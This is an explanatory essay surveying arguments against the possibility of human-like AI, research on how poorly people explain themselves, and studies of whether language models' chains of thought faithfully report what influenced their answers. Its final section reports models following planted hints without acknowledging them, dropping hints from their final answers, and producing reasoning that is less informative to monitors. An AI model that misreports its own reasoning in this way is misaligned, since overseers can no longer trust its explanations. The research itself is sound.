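They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that behaves appropriately in new situations. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set of those that suit situation s, the program must satisfy

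Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here n is the length of a situation's description, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as n grows, though not too fast. The fraction is the success rate of pure guessing. If 4 out of 1,000 behaviours are appropriate, guessing succeeds 0.4% of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better. Dr. Ingenia can fail most of the time, as long as her chance of finding such a program isn't negligible.

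Van Rooij and colleagues claim that this problem is still intractable. Roughly, a problem is tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. For an input of length 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of examples, each pairing a string of binary digits with a single digit, 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program predicts the single digit perfectly from the string, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that this problem is intractable.

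Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the single digits as behaviours. They could then test the program it produced on fresh examples. If it did better than a coin toss, a perfect program must exist, and if repeated attempts all failed, there almost certainly isn't one. The learning method would thus solve a problem that has no fast solution. The whole argument is therefore:

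1. Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable.
2. A fast method of learning human-like behaviour would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.
3. So there is no fast method of learning human-like behaviour.
4. So the systems that engineers train in the coming decades will not be human-like.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) rejects the second premise. D is informally described as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof allows it to be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. A method that learns human behaviour well may therefore fail completely on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case it can't be used to solve that problem.

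To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no network can feasibly learn to classify these photographs, which networks have done successfully since 2012. He adds that the proof would also make intractable the even simpler task of sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below the midpoint.

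Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly follow grammar. A learner can exploit this structure if it has suitable inductive biases, as children presumably do when they learn to behave like the people around them. Computer scientists have known for decades that no learner can do this for every possible distribution, because some distributions have no structure that it can find.

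One possible repair to the proof relies on the fact that people can carry out almost any procedure with pencil and paper, including encrypting a message. If D included only the messages and the encrypted text, no fast method could learn to predict one from the other. Guerzhoy replies that records of human behaviour could also include the intermediate steps, which would make learning easier. Leaving out a secret key would make the task impossible, but for a reason unrelated to human thought.

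Another difficulty is that the theorem's standard is low. Language models already beat guessing by a huge margin, since they often answer questions and a random string of letters almost never does. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that the theorem concerns increasingly complex situations, and that current systems succeed only because the situations are still simple enough. But the theorem doesn't give a level of complexity at which success must stop, so it can't support a forecast for the next few decades.

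Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is possible, and engineers may never find the right inductive biases. But his objection shows that the theorem fails as a proof about human behaviour. It applies only to learners that would have to work on everything.

### Systems too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith published *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* in 2022, with a second edition in 2025. They restate their case and answer critics in a new essay, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026). They say human intelligence involves nothing non-physical. Their argument concerns which physical systems mathematics can describe.

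1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. A computer can do only what someone can express in a mathematical model.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
4. So no computer will have general human intelligence.

They define a complex system as one that keeps evolving, depends on its context, constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings and has no fixed set of possible states. They put most weight on non-ergodicity, which means that the average for one case over a long time can differ from the average over many cases at once.

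They illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a coin toss multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. These average 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins and loses equally often multiplies their money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, a player who started with $100 typically has about 52 cents, but the expected wealth is about $13,150 because a few lucky players become very rich.

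Landgrebe and Smith use non-ergodicity to criticize machine learning. Developers test a model on data like the data they trained it on, and good results are evidence of future performance only if future data will be similar. If human life keeps generating new kinds of situations, a low error rate in training does not guarantee good performance in them.

This is a real weakness of trained systems, but it doesn't prove the conclusion, because a system with no guarantee of success may still succeed. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet anyone can model it in one line. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble is much simpler than a real complex system, so if real systems are impossible to model, some property other than non-ergodicity must make them so.

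Much of their essay answers two objections. The first rests on a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. They reply that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network, and that it assumes a fixed function to approximate. The second rests on the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, including the brain. They call the principle a conjecture and add that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody could measure.

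Both answers are reasonable, but they only defend the argument against people who claim to have proved that general AI is possible. The third premise still needs its own support. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a review of the book's first edition, Rapaport (2023) notes that the premise could mean either that mathematicians currently know of no method for modelling complex systems or that no such method could exist. The conclusion requires the second reading, but Rapaport finds evidence only for the first, along with an appeal to the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who doubted that mathematics would change so radically.

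The later essay has the same gap. Landgrebe and Smith accept that simulating a brain may be possible in principle, but say that the necessary models cannot be obtained in practice. They also claim that no machine will *ever* achieve general intelligence, which would make this practical limit permanent, but they do not prove that future methods must fail.

Rapaport also asks why the model has to be so good. People drive cars, hold conversations and cope with emergencies using incomplete knowledge, and they make mistakes. A self-driving car needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, which it can do without a perfect theory of traffic. He compares the argument to saying that people could reach the moon only by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

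The essay's own account of the brain supports him. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond appropriately to non-ergodic events without any preparation. So a physical system can act well in an unpredictable world without a complete mathematical model of it. They would need to explain why a computer can't do the same, and it isn't enough to say that nobody knows how to build one that can.

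Landgrebe and Smith also question the evidence that AI systems have become more capable. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, after finding flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited and signs that models had seen some solutions in training. Having seen the solutions raises a model's score, but several of the flawed problems rejected correct answers, which lowers it. Landgrebe and Smith concede that flawed tests don't show that the systems lack the ability.

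These arguments imply one testable prediction, that machines will fail on sequences absent from their training material. AI systems produced new mathematical proofs in 2026, which are hard to reconcile with a strict reading of that prediction.

### Exceeding the teacher

The oldest of these arguments is that a machine can't surpass the people who made it. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" but had no pretensions to originate anything. Turing discussed her remark in 1950 as one of the main objections to thinking machines. More recent versions of the argument are that engineers build their own mental limits into their machines, or that a system that learns by imitating people can at best equal them.

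1. A machine gets all its abilities from the people who built or taught it.
2. Nobody can pass on more ability than they have.
3. So a machine can't exceed the people who built or taught it.

Turing replied that machines often surprised him, because he hadn't worked out everything that followed from his own instructions. He also proposed building a simple machine and teaching it like a child, and expected its teacher to often know little about what was going on inside it. The second premise is false of human teachers, whose students regularly surpass them.

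The version about imitation is harder to dismiss. If a model learns only to predict what people will do next, it is not obvious how it could outperform them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small transformers only on games by players below a certain rating on the website Lichess. The models were given the moves as text, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings, and learned to predict the next character.

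One chess model learned only from games by players rated up to 1,000, and another only from games by players rated up to 1,300. In 300 games each against the program Stockfish, both earned ratings of around 1,500. The first model was therefore rated about 500 points above the best players it had learned from, a gap at which the usual formula predicts that the stronger player will score about 95%.

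It did so only at a low temperature. Temperature controls how the software chooses from the network's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the software picks each option with the probability the network gives it. At lower temperatures it favours the most likely option more strongly, and near 0 it picks that option almost every time. A common method is to raise each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and then rescale the results to add up to 1.

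Suppose that in some position every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks at random among six poor moves, so each poor move has a probability of 10%. A model that has learned these probabilities perfectly would play as follows.

| Temperature | Best move | Each poor move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 4.5% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 0.4% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

At a temperature of 1, the model is no better than the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds generally in their idealised setting. A model that exactly reproduces a mixture of players earns the average of their results, which can't be higher than the best player's result. So the maker's limit has some truth for a machine that only copies people.

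Choosing the most likely move works like a majority vote. The players agree on the good move more often than on any particular mistake, so the good move wins. This can help even with a single player, because someone who errs at random would do better by always making their most frequent choice. It can also combine players who are good at different things. If one knows openings and guesses in endgames, while another does the reverse, the good move will be the most likely choice in both phases.

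In real games, most of the benefit of a lower temperature came from a small number of positions, where one blunder could decide the result. Lowering the temperature from 1 to near 0 raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. It also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%.

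The vote fails when people share a mistake. If 60% of players fall for the same tempting move, a model at low temperature will play it every time and do worse than the players do on average. This may explain why a third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. Those players' choices in common positions varied less than those of weaker players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 often plays like one rated 1,500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1,500 doesn't play like one rated 2,000 who makes random errors. They also warn that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could.

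*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two further ways a model can outdo its sources. One is selection. Lawyers write more about law than other people, so a model that predicts text about law will mostly reproduce what lawyers say, and the same goes for every other subject. The other is generalisation, in which the model combines facts that no single source knew together. If one person writes that Ana works for a certain firm and another writes that the firm is in Oslo, a model may work out that Ana works in Oslo, although neither writer knew enough to say so.

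Experiments on these effects used invented facts, so that the language model couldn't already know the answers. In one, each of 100 simulated experts had only 20% of the facts right, and their errors were independent. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. Real people often share the same misconceptions, so a vote would help less outside the laboratory. Selection can still work in that case if people write more about what they know than about what they get wrong.

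All three methods start from what people wrote or did, but a machine that learns from results doesn't need human examples. AlphaZero improved at chess by playing against itself, and the rules determined who had won. Its makers supplied the rules and the learning method, but they couldn't have come up with its moves themselves.

Guest (2025) argues in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* that AI hides the human mental work on which it depends. One could similarly say that AlphaZero's ability comes from its makers, or that the chess models owe everything to the players on Lichess. This is a fair point about who deserves credit, but depending on human work doesn't limit a model to the skill of the people it learned from. One chess model learned only from the moves of players rated below 1,000 and became much stronger than they were.

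### Limits on doing and limits on being

Searle's argument is about whether machines understand, and it sets no limit on what they can do. He grants that the Chinese room answers perfectly, so if he is right, a machine could still diagnose diseases or prove theorems better than anyone without understanding what it was doing. The other arguments, if sound, would limit what machines can do, but by very different amounts.

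If Lucas's argument is right, a machine cannot establish certain truths of arithmetic that a mathematician can see, but it could still outperform people at medicine, engineering and most of mathematics. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that a program with human-like behaviour exists and deny only that anyone can find it by training, so their theorem would limit only one way of building machines. It would also limit only how closely machines resemble people, and a system could do a person's job better while behaving quite unlike a person.

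Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion would rule out much more, including any machine that copes with the open-ended situations people meet every day. The maker's limit would rule out even more, including any machine that beats its makers at anything. Chess programs have been beating their makers at chess for decades.

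## How well people can explain things and themselves

Quattrociocchi and colleagues count awareness of one's own errors among the differences between human and machine judgement. Their claim depends on people knowing fairly well what they understand and why they decide as they do. Psychologists have separately tested how well people explain how things work, such as a lock or a tax, and how well they explain their own choices. Someone who can't explain a lock can look up how it works, but someone who is wrong about why they chose a job can't look up the real reason.

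### Rating, explaining and rating again

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people believe they understand how things work in more detail than they do. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers.

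Next, the participants wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of these things, in which each step had to cause the next. They also answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. For instance, most people know that the slider of a zip joins the two rows of teeth, but fewer can say that it brings the rows together at an angle, so that each tooth slips into a gap on the other side.

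Rozenblit and Keil also tested whether people overrate other kinds of knowledge. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) reports that the illusion was absent for procedures, such as how to cook pasta, and much smaller for facts and the plots of films. One likely reason is that people can check these kinds of knowledge quickly. They can tell at once whether they remember the capital of Peru, but they may mistake knowing what a zip does for knowing how it works. People also explain mechanisms less often than they retell films, so they have fewer chances to discover gaps in their knowledge.

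The effect is reliable. Mills and Keil found it in schoolchildren (*Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, 2004), and Körner, Schütz and Petersen found it again for devices in three studies with 607 participants (*It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, 2024).

It is less certain what the fall in ratings measures. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz discuss the objection that people misread the first question, "How well do you understand how this works?", as asking how well they understand how to use the device. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* also suggests that people may read it this way. The first rating would then be an honest answer to an easier question.

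Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that after people had tried to explain how a zip works, they also gave lower ratings to their understanding of how snow forms. They can't have discovered a gap in their knowledge of snow by thinking about zips. Trying to explain one thing may lower people's confidence in general, or change how they use the scale. A fall in ratings is therefore weak evidence of how much a person knows about any particular thing.

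### Drawing a bicycle

Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the knowledge itself. In *The science of cycology* (2006), Lawson gave people a sketch of a bicycle without its pedals, chain and part of its frame, and asked them to draw the missing parts. She then asked them to pick the correct arrangement from four pictures, to check whether their mistakes were only due to bad drawing. She counted only errors that would seriously interfere with riding. The most common error was putting the chain around both wheels, where it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered.

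| Participants | Made an error in the drawing | Chose a wrong picture | Average self-rating, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 non-experts | 44% | 40% | 4.6, then 4.5 |
| 94 non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 60% | 55% | 4.2, then 4.0 |
| 68 cycling experts | 9% | 13% | 5.4, then 5.6 |

The hint did not help the second group. Lawson attributes that group's higher error rate largely to its different mix of men and women. Nearly all the participants who seldom or never cycled had learned to ride, and almost half owned a bicycle, so lack of exposure doesn't explain the mistakes. When another 58 non-experts could look at a real bicycle while they worked, only 16% made a mistake in the drawing. Perhaps people don't store the design because they can look at a bicycle when they need to know.

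The non-experts' ratings barely fell, although about half of them had made a serious mistake. They had to draw rather than explain, and nobody told them whether they were right. Their first ratings were a weak guide to their knowledge. In the first group, these ratings had a correlation of −0.43 with the number of errors, so differences in self-rating accounted for about 18% of the variation in errors.

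### Explaining a policy

If people hold strong opinions about policies because they overrate their understanding, asking them to explain how those policies work should make them more moderate. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) reported this effect in *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding*. A supporter of a carbon tax, for example, would have to explain how the tax changes prices, how prices change what people buy, and how that changes emissions. Participants who tried to give this kind of explanation rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions, while those who only listed reasons for their preference did not.

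The second part of this result, that explaining policies makes people's positions more moderate, has not held up. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated two of the experiments in three studies with 306, 405 and 343 participants. People again said they understood the policies less well after explaining them, but their positions did not become significantly more moderate. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, found that people who had set out their understanding took more extreme positions, the opposite of the original effect.

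The political climate may have changed since the first experiments, but these failures leave little reason to expect that showing people the gaps in their knowledge will change their politics. A person can admit to not knowing how a carbon tax works and still want one, because the opinion may depend on values or on trust in people who support the tax.

### Why people get by with partial explanations

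Shallow knowledge would be a serious handicap if people had to rely only on their own. In *Folkscience* (2003), Keil argues that people have a rough framework of what to expect in an area and add to it by drawing on what others know. A driver who can't explain brakes needs to know that a mechanic can explain them, and how to tell a good mechanic from a bad one. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010), Keil says that professional scientists may not be so different. Science succeeds partly because scientists have learned to use other people's understanding.

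This arrangement may also contribute to the illusion. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know something because they could easily get it from a search engine or an AI system. If so, better access to explanations could make people more confident without making them better at explaining anything themselves.

Even an expert has to leave things out. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, uses the philosopher J. L. Mackie's definition of a cause as an "insufficient but necessary part" of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result. Suppose a short circuit, S, starts a house fire because there is flammable material nearby, M, and no working sprinkler, N. Arson, A, could also have burned the house down. Then

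fire if (S and M and N) or A

The short circuit alone is not sufficient for the house fire, because a sprinkler would have put the fire out. The short circuit, flammable material and the absence of a sprinkler are sufficient together, but the other two would not be sufficient without the short circuit. This combination is not necessary, because arson would have had the same result. A complete explanation would also have to mention oxygen, the layout of the house and much else.

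Investigators explaining a house fire usually mention the short circuit and leave out the oxygen, since every house has oxygen and most don't burn down. This explanation is incomplete but true, and it names something people can prevent. It becomes misleading when someone takes it for the whole mechanism and concludes, for instance, that only the wiring is worth fixing.

People also tend to favour explanations with few causes. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo tested this in 2007 with imaginary patients. Suppose a patient has two symptoms. One disease, which affects 1 person in 1,000, would cause both. Two other diseases, which each affect 1 person in 20, would cause one symptom each. If those two diseases are independent, 1 person in 400 has both, so the pair is 2.5 times as likely as the single disease.

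Lombrozo found that people gave extra weight to explanations with a single cause. They preferred an explanation with two causes only when the figures gave it disproportionately strong support. This bias can save effort, and simple explanations are often right, but it makes people likely to miss a second cause when there is one.

### Reasons for a choice

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often explain their own decisions no better than an observer would. On their account, people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, so when asked for a reason, they infer one from general beliefs about what usually causes what.

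In their best-known experiment, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but none mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, learning a related pair raised the share of students who gave the expected answer, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said, for instance, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it.

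People also reported influences that had no measurable effect. In a study of 152 students, some read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown, and others read the same scene without a passage about the baby's messy crib. The average emotional impact of the two versions differed by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale, but 86% of the students who had read the passage said that it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read the passage predicted almost the same effect as those who had read it reported.

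This match between readers and non-readers is the best support for Nisbett and Wilson's account. If both groups relied on the general belief that grim details make a scene more upsetting, they would give the same answers. Under this account, people can still be right about themselves when the real cause is also an obvious one, such as when a person jumps at a loud bang and blames the bang.

The experiments have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. The researchers had looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although their predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Position or a word pair may also have been only one of several causes, so a student who said that her mother used Tide may have named another real cause.

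The effects are also differences between groups, which no participant could observe. A student who had read the passage about the crib could not know how the scene would have felt without it. She could only guess whether the passage increased the scene's impact, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that she didn't know what she felt as she read.

### Defending the wrong choice

In 2005 the Swedish researchers Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published an experiment that avoids some of these difficulties. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to swap in the other photograph.

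People noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time. The figure was no more than 26% even when it included people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. In the other cases, people explained why they had preferred a face they had in fact rejected. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness.

Such an explanation can't be faithful, in the sense of naming the factors that produced the choice, because earrings missing from the chosen photograph can't have made anyone choose it. Psychologists call a sincere but false account of one's own reasons a confabulation. Other answers are harder to classify, since someone who praised a woman's smile might have been remembering the smile of the woman they chose.

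Choosing between two strangers' faces is a trivial decision, so people may not have paid much attention. The researchers later set up a supermarket stall where shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and then sampled their favourite again. The jars had a compartment at each end, so the experimenters could turn them over and serve the other product. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps, although some of the flavours were very different. These experiments show that people can fail to notice a mismatch and explain it away, but not that the same people would misreport a choice nobody had tampered with.

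### Split-brain patients

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga found a more extreme form of confabulation in patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. Each half receives what the eyes see on the opposite side, and in most people the left half controls speech. An experimenter can give information to only one half of such a patient's brain by briefly showing a picture on one side.

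In the 1970s Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. two pictures at once. The left half of his brain saw a chicken's claw and the right half saw a snowy scene. When they asked him to point to related pictures, his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand, which the right half controls, chose a shovel. The shovel went with the snow, but P.S. explained that the claw went with the chicken and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

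The experimenters had shown the snow to the half of the brain that controls the left hand, so they knew why that hand had chosen the shovel. The speaking half saw the shovel but not the snow, and gave a reason that fitted what it knew. Gazzaniga called the system that produces such reasons the interpreter, and he thinks everyone has one.

Generalizing from P.S. to everyone is an argument from analogy, so it depends on whether the cause of his confabulation is also present in other people. P.S. confabulated because the part of his brain that spoke lacked the information. In a healthy brain the two halves are connected, but the part that speaks may still lack access to some of the processes behind a choice. When it does, people could plausibly invent explanations as P.S. did. Studies of the few patients like him can't show how often this happens in healthy people.

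### When people's reports are accurate

After people had made a decision, Nisbett and Wilson asked them what had influenced it. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980, in *Verbal Reports as Data*, that other ways of asking work much better. They proposed that people can accurately report what is in working memory while they do a task, and can often recall it just afterwards.

Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 in their head may say "340", then "68", then "408". These numbers are good evidence that the person worked out 17 × 20 and 17 × 4 and added the results, because most other methods would have produced different intermediate numbers. The same person can't say how they remembered that 7 × 4 is 28. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson note that people asked for their mother's maiden name recall it at once without knowing how.

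According to Ericsson and Simon, people's reports of their own thinking become unreliable when they never attended to the information, have forgotten it, or are asked for more than they attended to. Someone asked why they did something, rather than what they were thinking at the time, may offer a theory instead of a memory. Someone who has practised a skill until it is automatic may also have little to report, since fewer of the intermediate steps pass through working memory.

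People who simply say their thoughts aloud seem to solve problems the same way as people who work silently. In 2011, Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 comparisons and found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on accuracy. Asking people to explain their thoughts did change how well they performed, so an experimenter who wants to know how someone reasons should avoid asking for explanations while the person works.

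Even a good report is incomplete. A person multiplying 17 by 24 reports the intermediate results but not why that method came to mind. Ericsson and Simon's conditions therefore narrow Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion but don't refute it. People can often report what they were thinking about, but this may not include everything that affected them.

### How strong the evidence is for unconscious influences

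Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), went further and questioned whether people are unaware of these influences. They reviewed several areas of research and concluded that psychologists had exaggerated the role of the unconscious in decisions, partly because of poor tests of awareness. They argued that a good test should be reliable, focus on what drives the behaviour, be given as soon as possible, and be sensitive enough to detect everything the person knows.

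Vague questions can miss what people know about their own choices. In a well-known card game, players draw from four decks, two of which pay well but lose money in the long run. Early research suggested that players began to avoid the bad decks before they could say what was wrong with them. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked more detailed questions and found that players who chose well generally also knew which decks were better, which the earlier questions had been too vague to reveal.

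Newell and Shanks also object to the stocking experiment. Shoppers probably looked at the pairs from left to right and tended to favour the last one they examined. If so, position affected the choice only by setting the order in which shoppers saw the pairs, and a shopper who denied choosing by position was right. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal in this case.

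This defends the shoppers' denials better than it defends their reasons. A shopper who said that her pair was better made was wrong, since all the pairs were the same. She may still have been right that she chose it because it *seemed* better made, but she didn't know why it seemed so. Whether her explanation counts as accurate depends on how far back in the chain of causes it has to go.

In their comment *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014) welcomed the stricter standards but thought scepticism about unconscious processes was unwarranted. They have a point, because weak evidence for unconscious influences is not evidence that people know all the causes of their decisions. In *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, Shanks and Newell replied that many commentators had offered further support for their view.

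This dispute doesn't affect two results, because neither depends on proving that an influence was unconscious. In the choice-blindness experiments and the tests of Gazzaniga's patient, the experimenters knew enough about the real choice to show that some of the stated reasons were false. People can therefore give a fluent, sincere explanation that is wrong, and their sincerity doesn't help a listener detect the error. A better check is to change a factor the person named, or one they left out, and see whether their choice changes. Researchers also use this method on AI systems.

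Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often people confabulate in ordinary life. Experimenters detect false reasons by setting up situations where they already know what caused the person's behavior, and people are most likely to be wrong in those situations. Someone who explains why they took one job over another may be right, but nobody can rerun the decision with a lower salary or a shorter commute to check.

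## How well AI systems explain themselves, compared with people

A researcher can rerun a language model's decision with one detail changed. The first run does not affect the second unless someone includes it in the context window. If the change alters the answer, a faithful explanation should mention that detail.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues used this method in 2023. They added a bias to test questions, for example by suggesting that an expert favoured a certain answer. The models tended to follow the bias, but their chains of thought gave other reasons and did not mention it.

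In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Each model answered multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with one of six kinds of hint. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. In another experiment, the researchers trained models with rewards that made them rely on hints more, and the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

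Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 models with public parameters, some of them released in early 2026. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It depended little on a model's size, but it varied with the kind of hint and the judge.

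| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to a phrase search and three other models |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A label in the question's data gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
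| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods disagree most about hints that give a professor's opinion. Suppose a chain of thought contains the professor's opinion, a promise to solve the problem independently, and then an argument for the professor's answer. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement because the text mentions the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, so it could reject the same text. Neither method is clearly right, and a single percentage for a model's faithfulness doesn't show which one was used.

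The higher rates in Young's experiment are poor evidence that models have become more open about what influences their answers since 2025. He found an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 39% in Chen and colleagues' experiment. He attributes the gap to his more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Some models may also have switched to the hinted answer by chance, in which case the hint had no influence for them to report.

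Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted a hint. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for it in ordinary test questions. One sign is that a model contradicts itself when a question is reversed. For example, it might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether the second is longer than the first, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments is wrong, and the model may have produced both to fit an answer it was already going to give. Reasoning models did better than others but were not entirely faithful.

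### What a missing acknowledgement means

During a run with a hint, a model has no access to the answer it would have given without one, so if its explanation leaves out the hint, the model isn't necessarily hiding it. Similarly, the students who read about the crib in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment couldn't observe how they would have reacted without that description.

Some models mention the hint in their chain of thought and then leave it out of the answer they give the user. Young searched both for words such as "professor" and "grader", which appeared on average in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%.

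Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that final answers are usually short and nobody asked for a list of influences. Either way, the split-brain patient made his mistake because he lacked the relevant information. These models had just written about the hint, so they are more like a student who copies a neighbour's answer and then hands in a derivation.

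People who see only a model's final answer will miss many of the influences on it, and those who read the chain of thought will miss fewer. But even within one model, the chain of thought reveals some influences more often than others. Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Experiments that use only harmful hints may therefore make a model's explanations look more faithful than they are.

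Researchers can also test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer with half its reasoning missing, the missing half probably didn't produce it. The results varied widely between tasks, so a model may depend on its chain of thought for only some of its answers.

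Baker and colleagues argue that an incomplete chain of thought can still help people notice dangerous behaviour. Similarly, a burglar's diary may leave out his motives but still include the address of his target. Chains of thought may not remain this useful, however. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's written reasoning had become less informative to monitors.

### Adding 36 and 59

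Experiments with hints show that something influenced a model's answer, but not how the network produced it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces which patterns of activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, caused which others as the model added 36 and 59.

Researchers found two parallel paths for adding the two numbers. One estimated the total from their rough sizes. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. Neither path is enough by itself, but if the estimate puts the total between 88 and 97, say, 95 is the only number in that range ending in 5.

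When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This method is correct, but it isn't what the researchers saw the network do.

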